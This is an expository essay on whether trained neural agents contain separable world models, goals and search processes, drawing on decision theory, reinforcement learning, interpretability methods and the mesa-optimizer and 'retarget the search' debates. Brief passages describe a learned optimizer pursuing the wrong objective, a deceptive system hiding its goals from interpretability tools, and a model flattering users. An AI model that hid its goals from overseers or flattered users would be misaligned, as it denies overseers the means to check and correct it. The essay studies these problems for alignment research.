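# Whether trained agents divide into a world model, goals and a search process

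## Beliefs, goals and planning as parts of an agent

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The standard account of how it acts has three parts. The agent has beliefs about the world and what each possible action would lead to. It has an objective, which ranks the outcomes. It also has a planning, or search, process, which generates possible courses of action, predicts their outcomes and picks one whose outcome ranks high.

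Much reasoning about AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, largely accepts this account. Researchers ask whether a system has the right goal, whether it could understand the world very well and still have the wrong goal, and whether somebody could replace the goal and keep the understanding. These questions make sense if the system has separate parts to examine and swap. But the systems at issue are neural networks, which nobody assembles out of beliefs and goals. Engineers train a network until it performs well and then have to find out what is inside. It may contain a world model (internal information that lets it predict the results of its actions), an objective and a search process. It may also contain nothing that matches these terms, or the terms may be only a way of describing the network.

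### Utility and probability

The three parts are easiest to see in expected utility theory, the prevailing theory of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) breaks it into a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each outcome, a probability function $p$, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each way the world might be, and a rule that joins them. Under the rule, an act $g$ is worth

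$$EU(g) = \sum_i p(E_i)\,u(x_i),$$

where each $E_i$ is a way the world might be and $x_i$ is what the act leads to if the world is that way. A rational agent prefers the act with the higher total.

One of the encyclopedia's examples is a cook deciding whether to add an extra egg, which may be rotten, to an omelette. Suppose a large omelette is worth 10, a small one 6 and a ruined one 0. If the cook thinks the egg is fresh with probability 0.9, cracking it has an expected value of 9 and leaving it out is worth 6, so the cook cracks it. If a suspicious smell lowers the probability to 0.5, the expected value of cracking it falls to 5, and the cook leaves it out, even though the cook values each omelette the same as before. A hungrier cook, who values the small omelette at only 3, would crack the egg at the same probability of 0.5. Beliefs and values can therefore change separately, and a change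 in either can lead to a new choice under the same rule of maximizing expected value.

Whether anything inside the cook corresponds to $u$ and $p$ is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the subject as a theory of beliefs and desires as much as one of choice, but utilities and probabilities can also be derived from preferences alone. Representation theorems show that if preferences satisfy certain axioms (for example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then there is a utility function and a probability function that together reproduce them. Some theorists take utility to be a real psychological quantity, such as strength of desire, while others consider it only a convenient summary of the preferences.

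### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting numerical rewards, keeps the same components and adds time. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. When the environment is in state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with transition probability $T(s'|s,a)$, and the agent receives the reward $R(s')$. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is the probability of each action in each state, and for a trained agent the policy is the whole network.

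Rewards can come late, so an agent does badly if it looks only at the next one. A value function estimates the total still to come. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything that might happen and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

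$T$ and $R$ are facts about the environment, and an agent may or may not carry estimates of them, so they do not map directly onto the beliefs and objective in the three-part account. Many agents do carry a value function, but it is neither a belief nor a goal in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the transitions, the rewards and the policy all at once. For example, a stored value of 10 could stand for a certain reward of 10 or an even chance of 20, and nobody can tell which from the number alone.

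Reward is also a narrower notion than "goal". In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward numbers as a notation whose meaning lies only in the ranking of policies it induces. They also recall an earlier theorem by Abel and other colleagues, which shows that in any finite environment of the standard kind, rewards that depend only on the current state cannot express every way of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable.

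### Two agents at a fork

Reinforcement learning offers two broad ways to get a good policy. A model-based agent predicts and then chooses. It keeps an estimate of the transitions and an estimate of the rewards, runs possible courses of action forward through them, and takes the one that comes out best. A model-free agent stores what has worked. It keeps a value for each action in each state, looks up the highest, acts, and corrects the stored number by a fraction of its error:

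$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The fraction $\eta$ is the learning rate. The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent received, including the value of the state it reached, and the value it had stored.

Suppose the task is a single choice between two paths. The left path gives a reward of 10 and the right path gives 4. The trip then ends, so there is no future value to add. After enough practice, both agents go left every time. Then the reward on the left path drops to 0, and someone announces the change before the next trip.

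The model-based agent records that turning left leads to the left-hand box and separately stores an estimate of the reward in that box. The announcement changes this estimate from 10 to 0. On the next trip, the agent compares 0 for the left-hand box with 4 for the right-hand box and turns right.

The model-free agent stores only two numbers, 10 for left and 4 for right, so it cannot use the announcement. It turns left and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.5, the stored value for left becomes $10 + 0.5 \times (0 - 10) = 5$. That is still more than 4, so the agent turns left again, gets nothing, and the value falls to 2.5. It goes right on the third trip. It wastes only two trips because the learning rate is high; at 0.1 it would waste nine.

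Faster learning does not remove the difficulty. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, by Drummond and Niv, explains that a stored value is a sum over everything the agent can expect afterwards. The agent doesn't record what each expected outcome contributed to the sum, so if one of them turns bad, it cannot subtract that outcome's share.

An agent that stores values can look up the larger of two numbers with almost no computation, while an agent that plans faces a number of possible futures that grows exponentially with their length. Planning also depends on the accuracy of the model, and small errors accumulate with every step the agent simulates.

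A separate objective also helps an agent combine goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that has learned one route to a large cheese by way of a small blue one, and another by way of a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it goes straight up the middle and misses both small cheeses. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan.

### Outcome devaluation

Animal-learning researchers use the contrast at the fork as an experimental test. In the standard version, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the rat averse to the food while the lever is absent, for instance by injecting lithium chloride after a meal so that the rat feels ill. They then return the lever and count presses without delivering any food, so that a model-free learner can't discover by pressing that the lever leads to something it no longer wants. A rat that presses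 less must be combining what it learned about the lever with what it learned about the food.

Rats can plan or act from habit, depending on how much they have practised. Drummond and Niv describe rats that no longer wanted the food they had been trained to press for. Moderately trained rats pressed much less, while extensively trained rats kept pressing. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, give learning to drive as a human example. The learner plans each manoeuvre at first, but with practice changes gear automatically. Simulated agents in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* show the same pattern. They had learned to leave by a left-hand exit, and when the experimenters moved the goal to the right-hand exit, agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of that training changed course far more readily than agents with 320,000.

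In rats, habit and planning depend on partly different tissue. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum makes heavily trained rats sensitive to devaluation again, while damage to the prelimbic cortex makes lightly trained rats insensitive to it. This is good evidence that habit and planning are separate systems, but it leaves open whether the planning system keeps its beliefs apart from its goals. Animals also don't settle on one system. In an experiment that Drummond and Niv recount, rats learned while hungry to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When tested full, they kept pressing the lever, which looked habitual, but pulled the chain much less, which looked goal-directed.

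An agent can also pass the devaluation test without simulating anything. Carvalho and colleagues describe a kind of agent that stores, for each state, how often it can expect to visit every later state under its current policy. This table is called the successor representation. The agent values a state by multiplying those expected visits by its current reward estimates and summing the results. It passes the test because it keeps its rewards separate from its predictions. It fails when the route changes and the rewards stay the same, because its stored predictions are then out of date.

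Momennejad and colleagues used that difference in a 2017 experiment on people, summarised by Carvalho and colleagues. Participants learned that one starting point led in two steps to 10 dollars and another to 1 dollar. Then, without revisiting the starting points, some learned that the final payments had swapped, and others that the middle steps now led to each other's endings. Both changes reversed which starting point was best. Participants adjusted in both cases, but significantly better when the payments had swapped, which suggests a mixture of planning and stored predictions. So an agent can keep its reward estimates separate from its predictions and still do very little planning. If a network responds at once to a changed payoff, that shows only that it keeps the two separate, not that it plans.

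### What training leaves inside a network

In the fork example, it was clear what each agent contained because the example specified it. A neural network has no such specification. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The final layer determines the action or, in a language model, the probabilities of the next piece of text. Training usually starts with random weights. A program repeatedly runs the network, scores the output, calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the score, and adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it. In reinforcement learning, the score comes from reward, so actions that turned out better than expected become more likely.

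No step in this procedure refers to a belief or a goal. The score depends on the output, and agents that work very differently inside can produce the same output. While the left path still gave a reward of 10, both agents turned left every time, so a training process that scored only their turns would have given them equal scores.

More varied training narrows this gap but does not close it. Suppose the payoffs change daily and a notice at the entrance lists them. A network that compares the two numbers on the notice will do well, but so will one that has learned a separate response to each notice it has seen. The second solution uses more of the network's capacity as the number of notices grows, which is a reason to expect training to favour the first. This is not proof, and only a test on unfamiliar notices would show which solution the network had learned.

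Some AI systems have labelled parts because programmers wrote them in. The Go programs of the 2010s, for example, ran an explicit tree search around their networks, so researchers don't need experiments to find it. It is harder to identify what forms inside a network through training alone, and researchers have a small set of tools for doing so.

A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. A probe applied to the network with the notices might recover the payoff on the left. If it works on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations carry that information, though the network may not use it.

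Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information it represents. Researchers run the network on a notice that lists payoffs of 10 for left and 4 for right, and again on one that lists 0 and 4. Then they repeat the first run, replacing the activations at one place with those from the second. If the network now turns right, the activations at that place affect its choice. They could encode the left payoff or a finished decision to turn right. To tell which, researchers can patch the same activations into a run where the right payoff is -5. The network should turn left if the activations encode the payoff, since 0 is better than -5, but right if they encode the decision.

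Steering adds a chosen set of numbers to the activations while the network runs. Researchers often calculate these numbers by averaging the activations over inputs with some property, such as a left path rich in rewards, and subtracting the average over inputs without it. If adding the difference makes the network turn left more often, researchers can use it to influence the network's behaviour. Steering doesn't change the weights, and its direct effect ends when the addition stops.

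Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing to train the network on new examples or with a new score. After enough trips with an empty left path, the network would turn right. But this new behaviour could come from a changed estimate of the payoff, a changed prediction of where the left path leads, or a new habit on top of an old one that is still there.

Researchers and philosophers disagree about what such tools will find, if anything. One view is that training for competence across many situations produces a world model and a reusable search process that takes the objective as input. Another is that agents have only heuristics, which are learned rules that push towards some behaviour when certain features of the situation are present, and that "the goal" is a loose name for their combined effect. A third is that the observer makes the division, and a system has beliefs and desires to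 the extent that someone can predict its behaviour by assigning them to it. A fourth is that goals and beliefs are one kind of quantity, so that having a goal means expecting an outcome and acting to make the expectation come true.

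## What would count as separable parts in a network

Suppose a trained network steers a robot in a room with four numbered boxes. Each run starts with a note that lists the contents of every box and names one item to fetch. The robot drives to the right box 95 times in 100. It is natural to describe the network as having beliefs about where things are and a goal of fetching the requested item. That description could mean several things, some much easier to establish than others. The six criteria below run roughly from easiest to hardest.

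### Six criteria

The weakest test is decodability, which requires a probe trained on the network's activations to predict the requested item correctly on new runs. A network can pass this test without having a separate goal, because the network may never use the information or a powerful probe may work out the answer itself. For example, a probe that can recover the contents of the boxes and the robot's chosen box can infer the request from them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers proposed several remedies, such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise, but never settled how complex a probe should be.

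The second criterion is causal use, meaning that changing the information changes what the robot does. Activation patching tests this, but a patch that changes the robot's choice may have carried over a finished decision, as at the fork. It can also push activity through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over this possibility. Defenders of one patching method replied that its explanations still help people predict and control the network.

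The third criterion is the first to test separability itself. It requires that changing the goal leave everything else working as before. After switching the request from apples to bread, researchers check that the network still represents the contents of the boxes correctly and reaches its chosen box as reliably as before. The check on the box contents can mislead if the probe reads a layer before the edit, because it will show the beliefs intact even if the edit damaged them in later layers.

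The fourth criterion is recombination. Researchers combine the goal from one run with the beliefs from another and see whether the network does what a planner with that goal and those beliefs would do. Take an invented pair of runs. In run 1 the boxes hold, in order, apples, bread, coffee and dates, and the note asks for apples. In run 2 they hold coffee, dates, apples and bread, and the note asks for bread. Each combination sends a planner to a different box:

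| | Goal 1 (apples) | Goal 2 (bread) |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs 1 | box 1 | box 2 |
| Beliefs 2 | box 3 | box 4 |

Researchers now take the activations that they think encode the goal in run 2 and patch them into run 1. If they are right, the robot goes to box 2. If the patch did nothing, it goes to box 1, and if the patch carried a finished decision, it goes to box 4. Suppose they try 200 such pairs on each of two networks and get these counts, which are also invented:

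| The robot's action matches | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| beliefs 1, goal 2 | 164 | 30 |
| beliefs 1, goal 1 | 14 | 20 |
| beliefs 2, goal 2 | 18 | 146 |
| beliefs 2, goal 1 | 4 | 4 |

The patch changed the robot's action 186 times on network A and 180 times on network B, so a test that counted only changes would rate them about the same. But network A combined the new goal with its existing beliefs 82% of the time, close to its 95% rate without a patch. Network B did so only 15% of the time and mostly copied the action from run 2. Researchers should also patch the other way, by moving the beliefs from run 2 into run 1 and checking whether the robot chooses box 3.

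Outcome devaluation in rats is a behavioural version of this test. Abel and Ho write that the ability to combine goals with knowledge of the world is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Their example is a runner who wants to avoid injury, learns that stretching helps, and starts to stretch.

Network A may still be using memorised answers instead of planning. Four items can fill four boxes in 24 ways, and any of the four can be requested, so there are only 96 combinations of contents and request. A network that had memorised an answer to each could also respond correctly to a swapped request. Researchers can guard against this by leaving some combinations out of training. What they can conclude from a successful patch also depends on where they apply it. A patch close to the input does little more than rewrite the note, so its success shows that the robot follows written requests,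 but not that it has an objective of its own.

The fifth criterion is that nothing else in the network also steers the robot towards some outcomes. If the correct box was number 4 in 25 of network A's 36 failures, the network may have learned to avoid that corner whatever the note asks for. Swapping the request would then replace only part of its objective. Researchers can look for such patterns in the failures, or blank out the request and see whether the robot still favours some boxes. Neither check will catch a preference that only affects behaviour in situations they didn't try.

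Edited beliefs can leave remnants as well. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model went on to recommend flying to Rome to see the tower, but when prompted with a sentence that began with Rome and asked for the name of its tower, it did not supply "Eiffel". (Nor does finding where a model stores a fact reliably show where to edit it.)

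The last criterion is that the earlier ones also hold outside the training distribution, the range of situations included in the network's training. Researchers repeat the tests with new rooms, new items and differently worded notes. A network can pass because the new situations differ only superficially from the old ones. For example, repainting the boxes is a weak test for a robot that identifies them by number. This criterion probably matters most for alignment, because people will often want a capable system to pursue a new goal in circumstances that its training did not include.

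### Matching a network to an algorithm

Recombination is a special case of causal abstraction, a general method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers write down an algorithm with named variables. For the robot, it might have one variable for the requested item, another for the contents of the boxes, and a rule that outputs the box holding that item. They then propose a map between each variable and some part of the network's activations. To test the map, they run the network on an input $x$, replace the part that corresponds to a variable $V$ with its activations on another input $x'$, and make the same replacement in the algorithm. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of trials in which the two outputs agree:

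$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[f_{\text{net}}(x_i;\,V\leftarrow x'_i) = f_{\text{alg}}(x_i;\,V\leftarrow x'_i)\right].$$

The bracketed term counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. Network A scores 0.82 for its goal variable.

Even a perfect score does not show that the network runs this algorithm and no other. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accepts either. These algorithms have different intermediate variables, so a claim that the network uses one conflicts with a claim that it uses the other.

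The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search extensively through the places where such variables might be. They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. They also ran a second search, first for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then for interpretations of what those parts do. They found 85 such parts, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations each. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of all the networks had only one perfect match.

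More encouragingly, Méloux and colleagues found that networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. This fits the idea that varied tasks narrow down how a network can work. These networks are still much simpler than language models. They accept that the problem might fade in larger systems, but think somebody has to demonstrate and explain this.

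Whether an algorithm matches a network also depends on which mappings between them are allowed. A variable in the algorithm may share neurons with other variables, so researchers often transform the activations, swap one part of the result, and transform everything back. They usually allow only linear transformations, in effect rotations. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible transformation is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof's assumptions are fairly mild, chiefly that no layer loses information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it.

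Their experiments include networks that can't do the task. In one experiment, a language model reads that one of two people gave something to the other, and has to name the recipient. The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, matched this algorithm perfectly when the map was flexible enough, so much of the match must have come from the map. A learned map scored low when tested on names that weren't in its training data.

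Linear maps gave better evidence, because the match became good only as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't give a formal reason to prefer linear maps. So a high score for "goal plus beliefs" is weak evidence on its own. The same method should also score poorly on an untrained network, and the goal-plus-beliefs algorithm should predict better than rivals, such as a table of stored answers, on cases where their predictions differ. Decision theorists have a related problem, since different pairs of utilities and probabilities can fit the same preferences.

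### The smallest change that redirects a network

One can also define a network's goal as the smallest set of parameters that must change for the network to optimise something meaningfully different without losing capability. A building firm is easy to redirect because the same workers can build a different house from a new blueprint, whereas a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl is hard to redirect because somebody has to reshape the bowl.

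The share of parameters that must change to give a network a new goal is a rough measure of how separable its goals are. A network built around an explicit objective would need an edit in one small place, while a table of stored responses would need rewriting almost everywhere. A bundle of heuristics would fall somewhere in between, and perhaps only some new goals would be easy to give it. Researchers have had partial success redirecting a maze-solving network with small edits.

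A small edit can succeed without changing anything like a goal, though. Suppose a network at the fork compares two payoffs and turns towards the larger. Swapping its two output connections makes it turn towards the smaller. The network is as good at its new objective as it was at the old one, but the edit changed only the steering. To rule this out, the definition should require that edits to the same few parameters can produce a range of new goals, such as sending the robot after bread, coffee or dates. "Smallest" also depends on what one counts, since a change with a very simple pattern can alter many weights.

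### Judging goals by behaviour

All of these tests need access to the network's internals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses behaviour instead, and measures how well one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose that the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and that getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. They consider a family of predictions in which the probability of an action depends on its expected utility:

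$$\pi_\beta(a|s) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U|a,s]\right).$$

At $\beta = 0$ the predicted mouse moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it heads for the cheese more reliably. For a single choice among $n$ actions, the score is the advantage of the best of these predictions over a random guess:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(a|s) - \log\tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

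MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, so named because each prediction is as random as possible for the utility the agent obtains. The best prediction for this mouse gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for a coin toss, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always runs away from it, because $\beta$ can be negative.

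If nobody knows what the system might be pursuing, the method searches a class of utility functions for the best fit. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on agents in a small grid world. When they enlarged the target region, the score for the true reward fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it. The best-fitting utility function still scored high, because the agents always headed for the nearest squares of the target, and one that rewarded only those squares predicted this well.

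A high score is not evidence that the goal is a separate part. Before the payoff changed, the two agents at the fork would get the same score, although only one stored its reward estimates separately. The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

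Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections use odd cases. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese behaves like one wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every choice again looks equally good.

The measure handles these cases better than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. It gives zero in both because no value of $\beta$ makes one direction more likely than another. They object that zero is also the highest possible score here, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues present the score as how much evidence behaviour provides for a goal. Behaviour that can't affect an outcome provides none, so the mouse would score zero whether or not it wants cheese.

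The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or just to claim it. Or it may just want something yellow. Several of these goals fit everything it has done so far, and more experiments can rule out only some of them. The problem gets harder with two mice that react to each other, because predicting what either would do if it wanted the cheese requires working out what each expects of the other, and the computation quickly becomes unmanageable.

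Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the framework used to model it. That seems right, but it undermines the score less than the word "objective" suggests. Once researchers have fixed the environment, the outcomes and the class of utility functions, those choices determine the score, and other people can check it. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

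Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not encode goals directly, and that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise. The experiment only weakly supports such a general claim, because sorting points into two classes is hardly pursuing a goal, and a probe that fails on the weights of many different networks might still succeed on the activations of one.

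### Logging beliefs and goals

Chalmers wants researchers to build "thought logging" systems, which would use internal evidence to list an AI system's most important propositional attitudes as they change. Propositional attitudes are states such as beliefs and desires, each of which is an attitude to a proposition. For example, a person can believe that it is hot outside, or want it to be. The log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

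A list of active concepts would not be enough to distinguish a network's goals from its world model. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a whole proposition could be either a prediction or a goal.

Current methods are better at finding beliefs than goals. Researchers can train a probe for a network's beliefs about a board game because they can look up what is on the board, but they have no independent record of what the network wants. They can also find features without labels. One such feature in a language model is active when the model flatters the user, but Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone the aim. Models can also write out their reasoning, including their goals, but this is often an inaccurate account of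 what produced the answer.

Chalmers thinks such a log can be useful even if the system's architecture isn't built around beliefs and desires. In his broad sense, even a thermostat has attitudes, because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. A thermostat would also pass the recombination test. With the reading from one room and the setting from another, it would still switch the heating on or off correctly, although it has never compared two courses of action.

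## The view that capable agents contain a reusable search

People who expect capable networks to have separable goals usually also expect them to search, which a thermostat does not do. They think a network can only do well across many situations by working out what to do in each one, and that a process that can work out how to reach one goal can probably do so for others.

### Mesa-optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the best-known version of this view in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition depends on how the system works, regardless of what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did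 the searching. Likewise, an image classifier usually does no searching of its own, even though the training process searched for the weights that make it accurate.

If training produces a network that searches, there are two optimizers, each with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer. Programmers choose the base objective, which is the score used in training, but no one chooses the mesa-objective, which is whatever the network searches for. Training only ensures that pursuing the mesa-objective produced good scores.

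Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching the door in each of a series of mazes, and all the doors are red. Afterwards it enters a maze with a blue door and some red objects that aren't doors. It might head for the door, or it might navigate skilfully to the red objects. In the second case it has kept its competence while pursuing the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of preventing this inner alignment: making the network's objective match the one used in training. Outer alignment is the task of making the training objective match what people want. (The red-door failure doesn't require search, since an agent with a simple habit of approaching red things would fail in the same way.)

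### Why training might favour search

Either training has to find good behaviour in advance by tuning heuristics, or the network has to find it on the spot by searching for a good action in the situation it faces. Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of finding good behaviour in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still under consideration.

Their model has $N$ situations, each of which requires a completely different policy, and a training process that can supply $P$ bits in total. Building a network that can contribute $x$ bits of its own in each situation uses up $f(x)$ of the total. Training has to spread what remains over all $N$ situations, while the network can apply its full $x$ bits to the one in front of it. The best amount of search is then

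$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

As an invented example, suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, and a search process takes 600 of them to build and contributes 20 bits in every situation. With 10 situations, heuristics alone provide 100 bits per situation, while search and heuristics together provide only 40 + 20 = 60. With 100 situations, heuristics alone provide 10 bits per situation, and the combination provides 4 + 20 = 24. The combination provides more than heuristics alone once there are more than 30 situations.

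This argument relies heavily on the situations having nothing in common. If one heuristic works in many of them, training can optimize each heuristic more, and search becomes advantageous only in a more varied environment. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes many questionable simplifications. Their practical examples are games. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but the best chess and Go programs of 2019 used a hand-written tree search. They thought a network trained to play chess well without one would plausibly have to learn something similar. Researchers have since reported signs of learned look-ahead in a chess network.

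Their other argument is about compression. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a short search procedure can produce a lot of behaviour. A list of every correct turn in a long, complicated maze is longer than a general method for finding a path through any maze. Training with a strong enough preference for short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve every maze, even if it was trained on only one.

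Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons search might not appear. A penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out in advance. Training usually improves a network in small steps, and half of a search algorithm may be no better than none, so training might never reach a complete one. Most systems in 2019 used far more computation in training than in use, which favours doing the work beforehand. That last reason is somewhat weaker now that language models can write out long reasoning before they answer.

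### Just Retarget the Search

If a network has a search process that takes a goal as input, somebody could change the goal and keep everything else. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He makes two assumptions. One is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of mind learning about the same world arrive at roughly the same concepts. If so, an AI system may have an internal concept of something people would want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. The other assumption is that Hubinger and colleagues are right about search, and that the resulting search process can accept many different goals. The proposal then has three steps:

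1. Find the system's internal concept of the desired target.
2. Find its search process.
3. Make that concept the target of the search, by rewiring the search process or setting its input.

Wentworth claims that this completely eliminates the inner alignment problem, because people set the objective directly instead of hoping that training instils the right one. The claim follows if both assumptions hold, the tools for reading the network are accurate, and nothing outside the search steers the system. One commenter pointed out that a deceptive system would try to hide its goals from those tools. Another suggested running the tools from the start of training, before the system can hide anything.

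The outer alignment problem remains, since somebody has to choose the target. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" is easier to express in an AI system's own concepts than "human values". He also expects that engineers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is still forming. He wouldn't want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. As the system's concepts change, a target could also stop meaning what people intended.

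Wentworth accepts that either assumption could fail, but says this would probably damage many rival proposals too. He adds that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous, though that follows only if dangerous intelligence requires such a search. His overall plan has changed little since. The version in *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) still ends with looking through an AI system's concepts for a good target and retargeting the search.

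### General-purpose search

Many readers misunderstood what Wentworth meant by search, so he wrote a follow-up a few days later, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). It begins with the work of Ben, who helped run the forum where Wentworth posted. Over a couple of years, Ben had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas, build a prototype of an office and set rules for moderating online debates. He did most of these tasks only once, but did them reasonably well. Wentworth concludes that people have some general ability to take on almost any goal and work out how to achieve it.

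He calls the planning part of this ability general-purpose search, a process that takes any goal from a broad range and returns a plan that achieves it well. The process can use constraints to rule out a huge number of plans at once, without listing whole plans and throwing out the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store might notice that their calendar is nearly full but there are shops everywhere, so they find a free hour first and then pick a shop near wherever they will be. Frozen food has to go home quickly, so they choose an hour at the end of the day.

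Oliver Sourbut, another alignment researcher, thought Wentworth's definition too broad because it seems to include standard formulas that take in a problem and output the best answer in one step, without weighing any options. He would reserve "search" for processes that propose something and then evaluate it. The choice of definition affects what counts as finding search inside a network. *Searching for Search* (2022) says that researchers don't really know what search is.

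Wentworth also relies on the compression argument. Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training doesn't select for internal search, replied that training in practice favours networks with small weights, which don't necessarily have short descriptions. He argued that if training left most of a network's parameters free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. They could only roughly halve it before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq answered that the two kinds of simplicity may be closely related, and that engineers couldn't delete individual parameters if the freedom to vary was spread across many at once. They didn't settle the point, so compression is probably the weaker of the two arguments for search.

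Ben's job is good evidence that a mind can plan for goals it gets from outside. It is weaker evidence that a mind's own goals are stored in one place where they could be replaced, because Ben presumably has his own reasons for doing what his job requires, and a new assignment doesn't change them.

### Wentworth and Shah on heuristics

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Wentworth in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He thought retargeting was an interesting baseline, but doubted that the AI systems people should worry about would contain a retargetable search. He considered this a very specific claim about how intelligence works and found the arguments for it fairly weak. He also thought that search takes too much computation. A network that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or even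 a million, but then most of its skill is in choosing which plans to propose. For example, if a robot considers only ten routes, all leading to the kitchen, giving it the goal of reaching the garden won't get it there.

Wentworth answered that Shah seemed to be picturing brute-force search, and that much better kinds exist. One is A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, which scores each square by adding the steps taken to reach it and an estimate of the steps remaining. It explores the lowest-scoring squares first. Shah replied that he had algorithms like A* in mind too. The estimate depends on the goal, he said, so anyone who changes the goal must also change the estimate, and he wasn't sure how they would do that.

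Wentworth's answer was that a system can generate its own heuristics by relaxing the problem, which means temporarily ignoring some of its constraints. In a maze, it can ignore the walls. He uses straight-line distance as his example, but counting squares works in the same way. Take a grid four squares wide and three high, with an agent in the bottom left corner. A wall separates the second column from the third except in the top row. If the agent could walk through walls, its distance from a square in column $c$ and row $r$ to a target in column $c^*$ and row $r^*$ would be

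$$h = |c - c^*| + |r - r^*|.$$

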